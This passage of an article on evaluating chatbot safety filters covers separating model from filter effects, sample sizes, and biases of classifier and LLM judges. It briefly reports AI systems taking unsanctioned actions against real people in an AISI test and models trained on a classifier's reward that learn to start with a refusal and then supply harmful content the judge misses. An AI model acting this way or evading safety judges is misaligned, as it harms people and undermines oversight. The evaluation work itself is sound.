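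The whole system's improvement from BlenderBot 3 with its original filter to BlenderBot 3x with the retrained one is also unmeasured. It could be larger than the public test suggests, as Xu and colleagues expected. The only available estimate compares the 0.07% with historical rates of 0.10% to 0.16%, which varied by more than half while the model and filter stayed the same.

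## Running a comparison that separates the model from the filter

A developer who still has both models and both filters can measure what the BlenderBot 3x comparison left open. Much of the work comes before the first test, since nobody can recover drafts that the system didn't save. The steps are:

1. Write down the claim, the smallest difference worth detecting and the planned analysis.
2. Fix the versions of the models, filters, thresholds and replacement replies.
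3. Choose the prompts or the users.
4. Run the combinations of model and filter that the claim needs, and save every draft with each filter's score.
5. Give the replies to a judge who doesn't know which system produced them, then carry out the planned analysis.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that developers register the kinds of harm, the rates they want to detect, the sampling and the decision rule before they decide on a release. A developer who sees the results before registering these can choose to report raw or visible rates, with either of two denominators, for any of many kinds of harm, and may well find one figure that improved by chance.

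In the second step, settings matter as much as version numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the model's standing instructions, maximum reply length and temperature (which controls how random its word choice is) as part of the system under test. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings of two Llama 2 models. About 20% of single responses were harmful except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose with temperature. Both systems therefore need the same settings and the same number of drafts per prompt. For a filter, the settings include how much of the conversation it reads, whether it also screens the user's message, and what the system does after a block.

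### Which combinations each claim needs

| Claim | What to run | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The new model writes fewer inappropriate replies | Both models with no filter | Raw rates |
| The new model helps users who already have the new filter | Both models behind the new filter | Visible rates |
| The new filter is better | Both filters on one set of drafts | Catch rates and false-alarm rates |
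| Users see fewer inappropriate replies than before | Old model with old filter, new model with new filter | Visible rates |
| The model and the filter each contributed a stated amount | All four combinations | Visible rates |
| The new filter works as well on the new model as on the old one | The new filter on both models' drafts | Catch rate for each model |

For single replies, the tester needs only two sets of drafts to fill in the whole table. Each model answers the same prompts with no filter, and both filters score every draft. The tester can then work out what users would have seen with each combination of model and filter.

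Comparing two launches of a commercial chatbot usually supports only a claim about what users see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, describes stronger cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. Comparing results from two of those launches with the safeguards on would reflect changes to both the model and the filter.

### When the old model or filter is no longer available

If the old filter is gone but the log contains its decisions on the old model's drafts, the developer can still measure three of the four combinations. In the earlier example, the visible rate falls from 0.80% to 0.20% when the filter changes, then to 0.10% when the model changes. The developer can't measure the new model behind the old filter, so they don't know what the visible rate would have been if only the model had changed.

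If the old model is no longer available but its drafts are, the new model can answer the same saved messages. One judge should label both sets of drafts afresh, because the labelling standard may have changed.

If the operator saved only the replies that users saw, it can still run the new filter on those. In the earlier example with 10,000 drafts, 80 inappropriate ones got past the old filter, and the new filter would catch 50 of them. The remaining 30 get past both filters, so the old model's visible rate behind the new filter is at least 0.30%. (The true figure is 0.40%, because the new filter also misses 10 drafts that the old one caught.) If the new model answers the same messages behind the new filter and its visible rate is 0.20%, its rate is lower than the old model's, apart from sampling error. If its rate is 0.35%, the operator can't tell which model's rate is lower.

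If the old system's published rate is the only data left from it, that rate can serve as a baseline for a rough claim about the whole system, model and filter together. Collecting more data on the new system can't show how much of the change came from the model.

### Replaying stored drafts

Running both filters over saved drafts takes the fewest resources and exposes no users to the worse filter. Anthropic tested for false alarms on stored traffic when it released Claude Fable 5.1. It sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, though more than those of Claude Opus 5. However, Fable 5.1's own replies might trigger its filter more or less often than the older models' replies did.

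Replay is unreliable for longer conversations. Suppose the old filter let a draft through and the user replied to it. If the new filter would have blocked that draft, the user would have seen a change of subject and written something else. The rest of the saved conversation therefore only shows what happened under the old filter.

The two filters in the example disagree on 5.4% of drafts. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about half of 12-reply conversations would contain at least one. A replay would then cover about nine of the 12 replies on average, counting up to and including the first disagreement. In practice, disagreements probably cluster in hostile conversations, where the filter matters most, so a replay loses most of its data there.

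The tester can avoid part of this problem by picking one random point in each saved conversation and testing only the next draft. The tester can compare two models the same way, by having both write the next reply to the same saved conversation. But this method can't show whether users respond to a change of subject by calming down or by trying harder to provoke the chatbot.

### Closed tests with the filter off

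In a closed test, paid testers or simulated users talk to each system, and one group of conversations can run with no filter. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user, following a written description of a persona's aims and tactics. The simulated user responds to the chatbot's latest message, so the rest of the conversation can change when the filter replaces a reply.

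Both filters can score the chatbot's drafts in the unfiltered conversations without blocking any. This gives the model's raw rate of inappropriate responses and the share of them each filter would catch. Running more conversations with each filter switched on shows what users would see and how they react to replacement responses.

Testers' requests differ from those of ordinary users, so rates measured on them don't apply to everyday traffic. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user messages and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. The prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' messages.

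An unfiltered system also needs containment, especially if it can act as well as talk. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's test of systems that had access to the open internet and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, the systems took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. AISI then planned tighter network controls and monitoring that can stop a run in progress. A chatbot that only writes text poses less risk, but its unfiltered replies should still go only to testers who have agreed to read them.

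### Assigning live users at random

A live test measures what happens with real users. The operator randomly assigns each user to one of the systems, keeps them in that group when they return, and runs all the systems over the same weeks. If the operator randomly assigned single messages instead, each system would be continuing conversations that other systems had partly written.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even a real difference in survival in a clinical trial, where people are also assigned at random, doesn't account for side effects or cost. A filter's main side effect is false alarms, so a live test should log blocked drafts and have a sample of them judged.

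Including all four combinations of model and filter in a live test would give some users a filter that the developer believes is worse. An operator can avoid this by putting both models behind the new filter, as Xu and colleagues did with BlenderBot 3 and 3x, and comparing the two filters on saved drafts. The live test then shows how much the new model helps behind the new filter, and the saved drafts show how the filters differ on each draft.

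### How many replies to collect

The usual target for a sample is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, with a 5% risk of a false finding if the systems are in fact equal. For low rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of replies needed from each system is roughly:

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The table uses the exact version of the formula and the rates from the four-combination example.

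| Comparison of the two models | Rates to tell apart | Replies from each system | Inappropriate replies expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no filter | 2.0% and 1.0% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| Behind the old filter | 0.80% and 0.40% | about 5,850 | 47 and 23 |
| Behind the new filter | 0.20% and 0.10% | about 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

The new model halves the rate of inappropriate replies in every row, but detecting this takes ten times as many replies with the new filter as with no filter. The last column is nearly constant because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many inappropriate replies the test finds. To detect a halving, the test should find roughly 47 from the worse system, but the public test of BlenderBot 3x found perhaps 5 to 10.

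Kaur says that telling an inappropriate-response rate of 1.0% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. Published sets of harmful prompts are much smaller. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520, and a comparison using it would detect that difference only 23% of the time.

Checking whether a filter works equally well on two models takes even more drafts. To tell a 90% catch rate from an 80% one, the tester needs about 200 inappropriate drafts from each model. If 2.0% of the old model's drafts and 1.0% of the new model's are inappropriate, the tester has to generate about 10,000 drafts from the old model and 20,000 from the new one. Provocative prompts would produce inappropriate drafts faster, but the measured catch rates would then apply only to replies to such prompts.

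A tester who checks the results every day and stops as soon as the difference is significant will report too many false findings. Stopping once the estimates are precise enough, whichever system is ahead, largely avoids this. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps an evaluation running where its estimates are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough.

### Testing both systems on the same prompts

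The sample sizes above assume that each system answers different prompts. When both answer the same ones, each prompt gives a pair of results, and McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the results differ. If the systems were equally safe, each would be equally likely to do better on any of these prompts. If there were five such prompts and the new system did better on all of them, the two-sided *p*-value would be 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With six, it would be 0.03.

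Pairing is particularly useful for filters because both can score the same draft. In the example with 10,000 drafts, inappropriate replies that get past the old filter make up 0.80% of all drafts, and those that get past the new one make up 0.40%. Testing each filter on its own sample would take about 11,700 labelled drafts in total. Running both on one sample takes about 2,900 drafts, and the judge has to label only the 160 or so on which the filters disagree.

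Testing two models on the same prompts helps most when they tend to fail on the same ones. To distinguish raw rates of 2.0% and 1.0%, about 780 prompts are enough if the new model fails only where the old one also fails. If their failures are unrelated, the test still needs about 2,300.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) used a paired comparison to test whether a method of speeding up language models weakens their refusals. It gave each model 472 harmful requests with and without the method, then counted the replies that changed from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe. On one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the share of harmful replies rose from 46.6% to 65.0% when the prompt also told the model not to refuse.

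The researchers also reran the unmodified models four times with the prompts in a different order, because the same model can give slightly different replies when the computer processes requests in different batches. In 84 comparisons between reruns, the share of harmful replies moved by up to 2.75 percentage points. A tester could similarly estimate the noise by running the old chatbot twice.

A developer who wants to show that an upgrade did no harm needs more than a non-significant difference, which may only mean that the test was small. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues treated a change as equivalent to zero only if its 90% confidence interval lay between −3 and +3 percentage points. That margin may suit harmful shares near 50%, but it is far too wide for a chatbot with a visible rate of 0.4%, because a rise to 2% could count as no change.

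### Replies from the same conversation

Replies in one conversation tend to be good or bad together, because a hostile user may provoke several inappropriate replies in a row. A hundred replies from ten conversations therefore contain less information than a hundred replies from a hundred conversations. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the average number of replies per conversation and ρ measures how alike replies in the same conversation are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

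With BlenderBot 3's average of 12.1 replies per conversation and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be about 2.1. Distinguishing a rate of 0.80% from one of 0.40% would then take about 12,300 replies from each system, or just over 1,000 conversations. If labelling is expensive and conversations are plentiful, the tester can instead label one random reply from each of 5,850 conversations per system. This needs no correction for clustering as long as each conversation comes from a different user.

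Simulated conversations built from a few scenarios have the same problem. Anthropic's new test on covert influence campaigns generates 10 conversations from each of 16 scenarios. With a ρ of 0.1, those 160 conversations would provide about as much information as 84 independent ones.

Taking several samples per prompt can also make a rate ambiguous. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, which reports harmful output in 4 of 328 cases but mentions that the model answered each prompt five times. The rate per prompt is 1.2%. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been bad, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

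When testers adapt to what they see, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial. An expert who tries a hundred phrasings, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. To run a second, a different tester would have to start from scratch. Even separate runs may not be independent. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the AISI test came from one system in a single sustained effort, and accounts and files it had left online were found and reused in later runs.

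### When a test finds no failures

If a test finds no inappropriate replies, the true rate could still be above zero. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of independent replies. Kaur calculates that no failures in 520 prompts is consistent with a rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174.

A strong filter makes it common for a test to find no failures, whichever model is behind it. In the running example, 0.20% of the old model's replies are inappropriate and get past the new filter, compared with 0.10% of the new model's. A test with 520 replies from each model would find no failures for the old model 35% of the time and none for the new one 59% of the time. In about a fifth of such tests, neither system would have any failures, even though one shows users twice as many inappropriate replies as the other.

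Kaur does not dismiss clean results. No failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which strongly favours the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is almost no evidence for either rate.

The tester also needs to know whether the prompts could have produced a failure at all. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a system known to have the problem, and observes that almost no laboratory reports the result. In a filter comparison, the unfiltered conversations can serve this purpose. If they contain no inappropriate replies either, the prompts were too mild to test the filter. If they contain 10 and the filter blocks them all, that is some evidence that the filter works, but blocking 10 out of 10 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

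### How Anthropic and AISI state filter conditions

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, share one model, and Anthropic says it will state in each section of its system card which of the two it tested. It ran its tests of harmful requests without the production safeguards and shows the results for earlier models alongside. The table leaves a cell blank where a combination doesn't exist, such as Mythos 5 on the consumer website. When Anthropic removed two tasks from another test and added seven, it reran the test on three earlier models as well as Fable 5.1, so the baseline results come from the same period as the new ones.

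The product names are a less reliable guide to the test conditions. In the system card's introduction, they stand for two levels of safeguards. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic says it uses "Mythos 5.1" for the model without standing instructions and "Fable 5.1" for the model with the consumer website's instructions, yet several tables in that chapter list both sets of results under Fable 5.1. The system card also describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. Readers therefore have to check the description of each test.

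One of Anthropic's tests does compare the safeguarded systems. It reran its automated audit, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour, under these conditions:

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | All | All except those for cybersecurity |
| After a block | An older Claude model may take over | The block stands and no other model takes over |
| Older model used | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology and AI research | None |

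Handing conversations to an older model made several scores slightly worse, because the older model behaved less well on those measures. Switching on a filter can therefore increase some kinds of bad behaviour when another model writes the replacement for a blocked reply. The rerun used about 720 conversation-only scenarios, whereas the main audit used about 2,100 and included work on simulated computers, so subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't give the effect of the safeguards.

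Anthropic and AISI both explain how testing without safeguards limits their results. Anthropic ran one cybersecurity benchmark with every safeguard off and warns that its scores may not be comparable with public rankings of systems tested as sold. AISI says it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do, and that the public can't buy the models in that configuration.

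Summaries can easily leave out such conditions. In its list of publications, AISI summarises a September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra in one sentence, reporting that the model took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The sentence doesn't mention whether the classifiers were on, so anyone quoting the comparison should check the full post first.

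## Scoring replies when the judge is also a classifier

Comparing two chatbots behind a strong filter can take more than 20,000 labelled replies from each. Few developers can pay people to label that many, so they often use a classifier or a language model as the judge. The cheapest judge is a classifier they already have, such as the filter itself.

### Using a filter as the judge

A classifier used as both filter and judge flags almost none of the replies it has already passed. If it processes the same text with the same threshold both times, it classifies each reply the same way, and the measured rate of inappropriate responses among visible replies is zero.

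Take the earlier example in which one model writes 10,000 drafts. The old filter lets 80 inappropriate drafts through and the new filter lets 40 through. Each also wrongly blocks 240 acceptable drafts that the other passes. If no judge objects to the replacement replies, the measured visible rates are:

| Judge | Old filter in use | New filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Old filter | 0% | 2.5% |
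| New filter | 2.9% | 0% |

With the new filter as judge, the upgrade seems to have removed every inappropriate reply. The new filter flags 2.9% of the old system's replies, including 50 that are inappropriate and 240 acceptable ones flagged by mistake. The same upgrade seems to have made the chatbot worse when the old filter is the judge.

### Training and scoring with the same classifier

A model trained on a classifier's labels also tends to score well when that classifier is the judge. Qwen3Guard's developers used a separate language model to evaluate their chatbot for this reason. Xu and colleagues did not do this when they tested ways to make a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 safer.

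The researchers used their retrained filter both to select training examples and to score the resulting models. They first used it to find unsafe replies in the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3. They trained some versions of the model to avoid those replies, and others to give a canned message in the same situations. Each version then generated new replies, and the researchers used the same filter to measure what share of them were safe. The quality score came from a second classifier, the one that rates replies as good or bad.

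| Version of the model | Safe, friendly conversations | Safe, most hostile conversations | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Trained on replies that the quality classifier labelled | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies to avoid | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| The same as the second row, plus one canned message | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus varied canned messages | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
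| Varied messages, with training not to use them in safe conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| The previous row, plus unsafe replies to avoid | 100% | 99.8% | 88.8% |

Much of the rise to over 99% is probably real, because a message suggesting a change of subject is nearly always safe and even a weak judge can recognise it. Using the same classifier to filter and score replies also doesn't guarantee a high score. Training the model to avoid replies the filter flagged raised its score in hostile conversations only from 59.8% to 64.8%, and the model often wrote incoherent messages.

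The model may have learned to write the kinds of unsafe reply that the filter missed in the training data, and the filter will probably miss them again when it scores the model. The filter still flagged 0.2% to 0.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations, but this may be well below what people would have found. Xu and colleagues did not report a human check of these safety scores.

The quality score is also circular, but the researchers partially checked it by measuring how closely each version's replies matched the wording of reference replies that members of their lab provided.

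| Training data added | Quality score | Overlap with reference replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Good and bad replies, labelled by a classifier trained only on users' reactions | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Good replies only, labelled by the quality classifier | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good and bad replies, labelled by the quality classifier | 90.4% | 17.48 |

Labels from another classifier produced most of the gain in the quality score, so the gain does not come entirely from using the same classifier as labeler and judge. But the two classifiers shared some training data and may make some of the same errors. The last two rows have almost the same quality score, which by itself would suggest that the bad examples added nothing, but only the last row shows a clear gain in overlap.

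After the first round of training the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the researchers analysed its errors and noticed that the quality classifier was missing replies with repeated phrases or poor punctuation. They added simple rules to catch these. They also had crowdworkers and website visitors, not the classifier, evaluate the finished model.

### Groups that depend on the filter

A filter can affect the results even when people do the judging. Xu and colleagues divided BlenderBot 3's public conversations into standard and adversarial ones. They called a conversation adversarial if the filter in use at the time had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so one flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages. This rule put 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations in the adversarial group.

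The researchers call the split relatively arbitrary, but crowdworkers rated 23.0% of users' messages in the adversarial group inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the standard group.

A new filter would move some conversations from one group to the other. Suppose it flags more messages, and conversations containing 200,000 of the chatbot's replies move from the standard group to the adversarial one. If 1.2% of those replies are inappropriate, the rate in the standard group falls from 0.59% to 0.52%, because the conversations that moved were worse than that group's average. The rate in the adversarial group also falls, from 2.4% to about 2.2%, because the same conversations are better than that group's average. The chatbot seems to have improved in both kinds of conversation, although no reply has changed and the overall rate is still 1.1%. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

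*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) reports a similar effect in the opposite direction. The paper studies Google's Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. Researchers had used it to sort the prompts in a well-known test set, RealToxicityPrompts, into toxic and non-toxic, and they usually report a model's results for each group separately. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

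Sorting the prompts by the new scores made models look more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. The prompts that moved out of the toxic group were probably milder than those that stayed but harsher than most non-toxic prompts, so moving them raised both averages. A tester can avoid such shifts by sorting all the conversations with the same version of one classifier, whichever filter was running.

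### A different judge with the same blind spots

Using a different classifier as the judge keeps the filter from scoring its own decisions, but the judge may miss the same replies as the filter. Lee, Moon and colleagues tested this with Jev, the commercial classifier whose two versions they compared, on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. Jev rated 30 of them safe with high confidence.

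Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 29 of the 267 replies, or 10.9%. If its errors were unrelated to Jev's, it would have passed about 3 of the 30 that Jev missed, but it passed 15. WildGuard passed 16.

Suppose Jev is a chatbot's filter and blocks every harmful reply except those 30. Llama Guard 3, as the judge, would confidently pass half of the harmful replies that users saw. A tester who knew only Llama Guard 3's overall record would expect it to pass about a tenth.

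More capable models did not solve the problem. Lee, Moon and colleagues trained chatbot models with Jev's scores as the reward and asked two people to label 200 of the models' replies. Jev had confidently passed 10 replies that the final human labels marked as harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. However, the two people did not both call any of these 10 replies harmful, and across the whole sample they agreed only slightly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

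The training runs also show that a judge's scores can overstate progress when the model has trained on them. Lee, Moon and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as a second judge. In one run, training removed the failures that Jev detected much faster than the ones it missed. The share of replies to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe fell by 71%, from 13.9% to 4.0%, but the share that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe and Jev confidently passed fell by only 25%, from 1.74% to 1.30%.

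When WildGuard supplied the reward instead, the conclusion depended on which model was the second judge. In one run, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe fell from 8.8% to 0.4%. But harmful replies that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01%, as judged by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Most of the replies behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe.

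The rise was statistically significant in one of the two runs, and nobody checked those replies by hand. It still suggests why a tester should use at least two judges and have people read a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree. People should also read a sample of the replies that every judge passes, since any errors the judges share would be among them.

### New scores for the same replies

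A judge can also change between two measurements. Pozzobon and colleagues examined this in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the older models' scores. In April 2023, they rescored the saved replies of all 37 models with the version of the Perspective API then in use. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking.

OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic. Microsoft's TNLG v2 7B scored 9.6% both times but dropped two places because other models' scores changed. HELM had been running for only about six months.

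The same problem affected research on making models less toxic. UDDIA's developers had compared their method with figures from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's published replies a few months later, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring affected some methods more than others, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than before. A historical baseline can therefore mislead unless the tester rescores its replies.

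The documentation for the Perspective API said scores could change without notice, so a researcher might not have known about an update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of replies and rescoring it whenever a benchmark adds a model. If those scores change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore all the earlier models.

By contrast, the update to Jev had little effect, since its two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of the items in each dataset. A tester cannot know whether an update matters without rescoring stored replies.

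When a language model is the judge, its instructions can matter as much as its version. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge, used each prompt to label the same set of replies, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests.

DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points, depending on the prompt given to the judge. Some prompts asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and others for an overall one, and some gave the judge an expert persona. But even prompts that differed only in phrasing gave rates up to 20.1 points apart. A developer who reworded the judge's prompt between two releases could report a large improvement or decline in a model that had not changed.

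DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with all 12 judge prompts, and GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. The order of models with closer rates was less stable. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some prompts and a lower rate with others. Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so small changes in the prompt's wording may change the judge's decision. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which prompt was most accurate.

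Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, found much smaller differences when they changed the judge in a test of robots' safety decisions. They rescored five models with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in place of GPT-5, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Their judges saw a reference answer and checked specific points, such as whether the reply identified the hazard. A program scored the choice between broad responses, such as going ahead or refusing, by comparing it with the reference, without a judge. They also kept the judge's instructions the same, while Zhang varied them.

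These results suggest that a judge with detailed criteria and a reference answer is less sensitive to a change of model. However, the accuracies ranged from about 13% to 62%, and a shift of 1.5 points would matter more for a chatbot with a visible rate of 0.4%, because it is nearly four times that rate.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people label some of the same replies as the judge, a tester can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the result. The judge's sensitivity is the share of inappropriate replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. The rate it reports includes correct flags and false alarms:

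flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as judges.

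If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.2% of a chatbot's replies, the true rate of inappropriate replies is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.22%. Of 10,000 replies, about 22 are inappropriate, and the judge flags about 20 of them along with about 100 acceptable replies.

False alarms on this scale hide most of the difference between two good systems. Here is how the same judge would score the four combinations of model and filter from the earlier example:

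| System | True visible rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old filter | 0.80% | 1.71% |
| New model, old filter | 0.40% | 1.36% |
| Old model, new filter | 0.20% | 1.18% |
| New model, new filter | 0.10% | 1.09% |

Replacing both the model and the filter cuts the true rate eightfold but the flagged rate by only 36%. Raising the judge's specificity from 99% to 99.5% has a larger effect. For the chatbot with a true rate of 0.22%, the flagged rate drops from 1.2% to about 0.70%, or by 42%, even though the replies are the same.

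A judge's misses and false alarms can also cancel out, but when inappropriate replies are rare, there are too few misses to offset the false alarms. This judge therefore overstates true rates below about 9% and understates higher ones. People marked about half of a sample of EmbodiSafety replies as failures. GPT-5 disagreed with them on 6% to 7% of the replies, but many of its errors offset each other in the total.

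The correction sometimes gives a negative rate, as it does if the judge in the example flags only 0.9% of replies. The tester can report zero, but should also suspect that the judge's specificity on these replies is higher than estimated.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues call the human-labelled replies a calibration set. Its size affects the precision of the corrected rate, because the tester only has estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is the sum of three terms, divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²:

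- flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) ÷ the number of replies the judge scored
- (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ the number of acceptable replies in the calibration set
- true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ the number of inappropriate replies in the calibration set

Suppose the judge in the example scores 10,000 replies, and people label a calibration set of 1,000 acceptable and 100 inappropriate replies. The judge flags 10 of the acceptable replies and 90 of the inappropriate ones. With Lee, Zeng and colleagues' small adjustment to the formula, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 0.9%. This interval is too wide to tell any of the four systems in the table apart.

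Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 10 false alarms. Having the judge score a million replies instead of 10,000 would lower the upper end of the interval only to about 0.8%. Labelling more inappropriate replies would hardly help either.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between the two kinds of reply. In this example, it gives a ratio of about 26 acceptable replies to one inappropriate reply. The rule uses the flagged rate to approximate the true rate, but this approximation is inaccurate when most flags are false alarms. Using the corrected rate of 0.22% instead raises the ratio to about 140 to one.

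Their simulations show why the correction is still worthwhile when failures are common. They used a judge whose two error rates were 30% and 10%, with 1,000 scored replies and 200 calibration labels. Ordinary confidence intervals for the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

When failures are rare, human labels may give a more precise estimate of the failure rate if they are used directly rather than to calibrate a judge. With a true rate of 0.22% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's specificity must exceed about 99.8% for calibration to be the better use of the labels, even if the judge scores unlimited replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues examined seven judges in a test based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies, and found none accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

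A tester can also have people check the judge's flags. In the example, they would read the 120 flagged replies and find about 20 inappropriate ones. They would then read a random 1,000 of the 9,880 unflagged replies and probably find none. The judge could still have missed up to about 30 inappropriate replies among all the unflagged ones, so between 20 and 50 of the 10,000 would be inappropriate, or 0.2% to 0.5%. This takes 1,120 labels, about as many as the calibration set, but gives a narrower range and needs no assumptions about the judge's accuracy.

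Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert such a limit into a maximum flagged rate. The judge in the example would flag 1.89% of replies from a chatbot exactly at a 1% limit. With the same calibration set and 10,000 scored replies, the flagged rate has to be below about 1.33% to keep the risk of wrongly approving the chatbot at 5%, so the chatbot with a flagged rate of 1.2% passes. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, any flagged rate below about 1.67% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss of statistical power from estimating these error rates the "Oracle Gap".

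### Why one system's error rates may not fit another

The calibration set can have a different share of inappropriate replies from the chatbot's output, so a tester can include extra inappropriate ones. This helps because finding 100 at a rate of 0.22% would mean reading about 45,000 replies. But the correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the chatbot's replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues justify this by noting that testers normally use the same judge and prompt for both.

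Using the same judge and prompt isn't enough to make inappropriate-response rates comparable if the filter has changed. Suppose a model writes 1,000 inappropriate drafts, and the judge and the new filter each miss 100 of them. If 50 of the drafts they miss are the same, the judge catches 50 of the 100 inappropriate replies that reach users, so its sensitivity is 50% on those replies, compared with 90% on all the drafts. Lee, Moon and colleagues found about this much overlap between the misses of Jev and Llama Guard 3.

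With a true visible rate of 0.20% and a specificity of 99%, the judge flags about 1.10% of replies. A tester who calibrated the judge on unfiltered drafts would use a sensitivity of 90% in the correction formula and get 0.11%, about half the true rate with the new filter.

Small differences in specificity can cause larger errors. If the new model discusses sensitive subjects more openly, the judge's specificity on its replies might be 98.8% instead of 99%. Using the old value would then add about 0.22 percentage points to the corrected rate, more than the entire true rate with the new filter. Prepared messages can make the corrected rate too low instead. A judge rarely flags them, so its specificity rises when the filter replaces more of the model's drafts with them.

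Zhang found that changing the judge can shift two systems' results in opposite directions. Two of the prompts differed mainly in whether the judge assessed each claim separately or the reply as a whole. Switching from the claim-by-claim prompt to the whole-reply prompt raised DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies from 21.1% to 31.8%, but lowered MiniMax M2's from 4.2% to 0.5%. Because the rates moved in opposite directions, no single pair of error rates could correct both models' results under both prompts. Zhang also cites a study by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in the style of a model's replies raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

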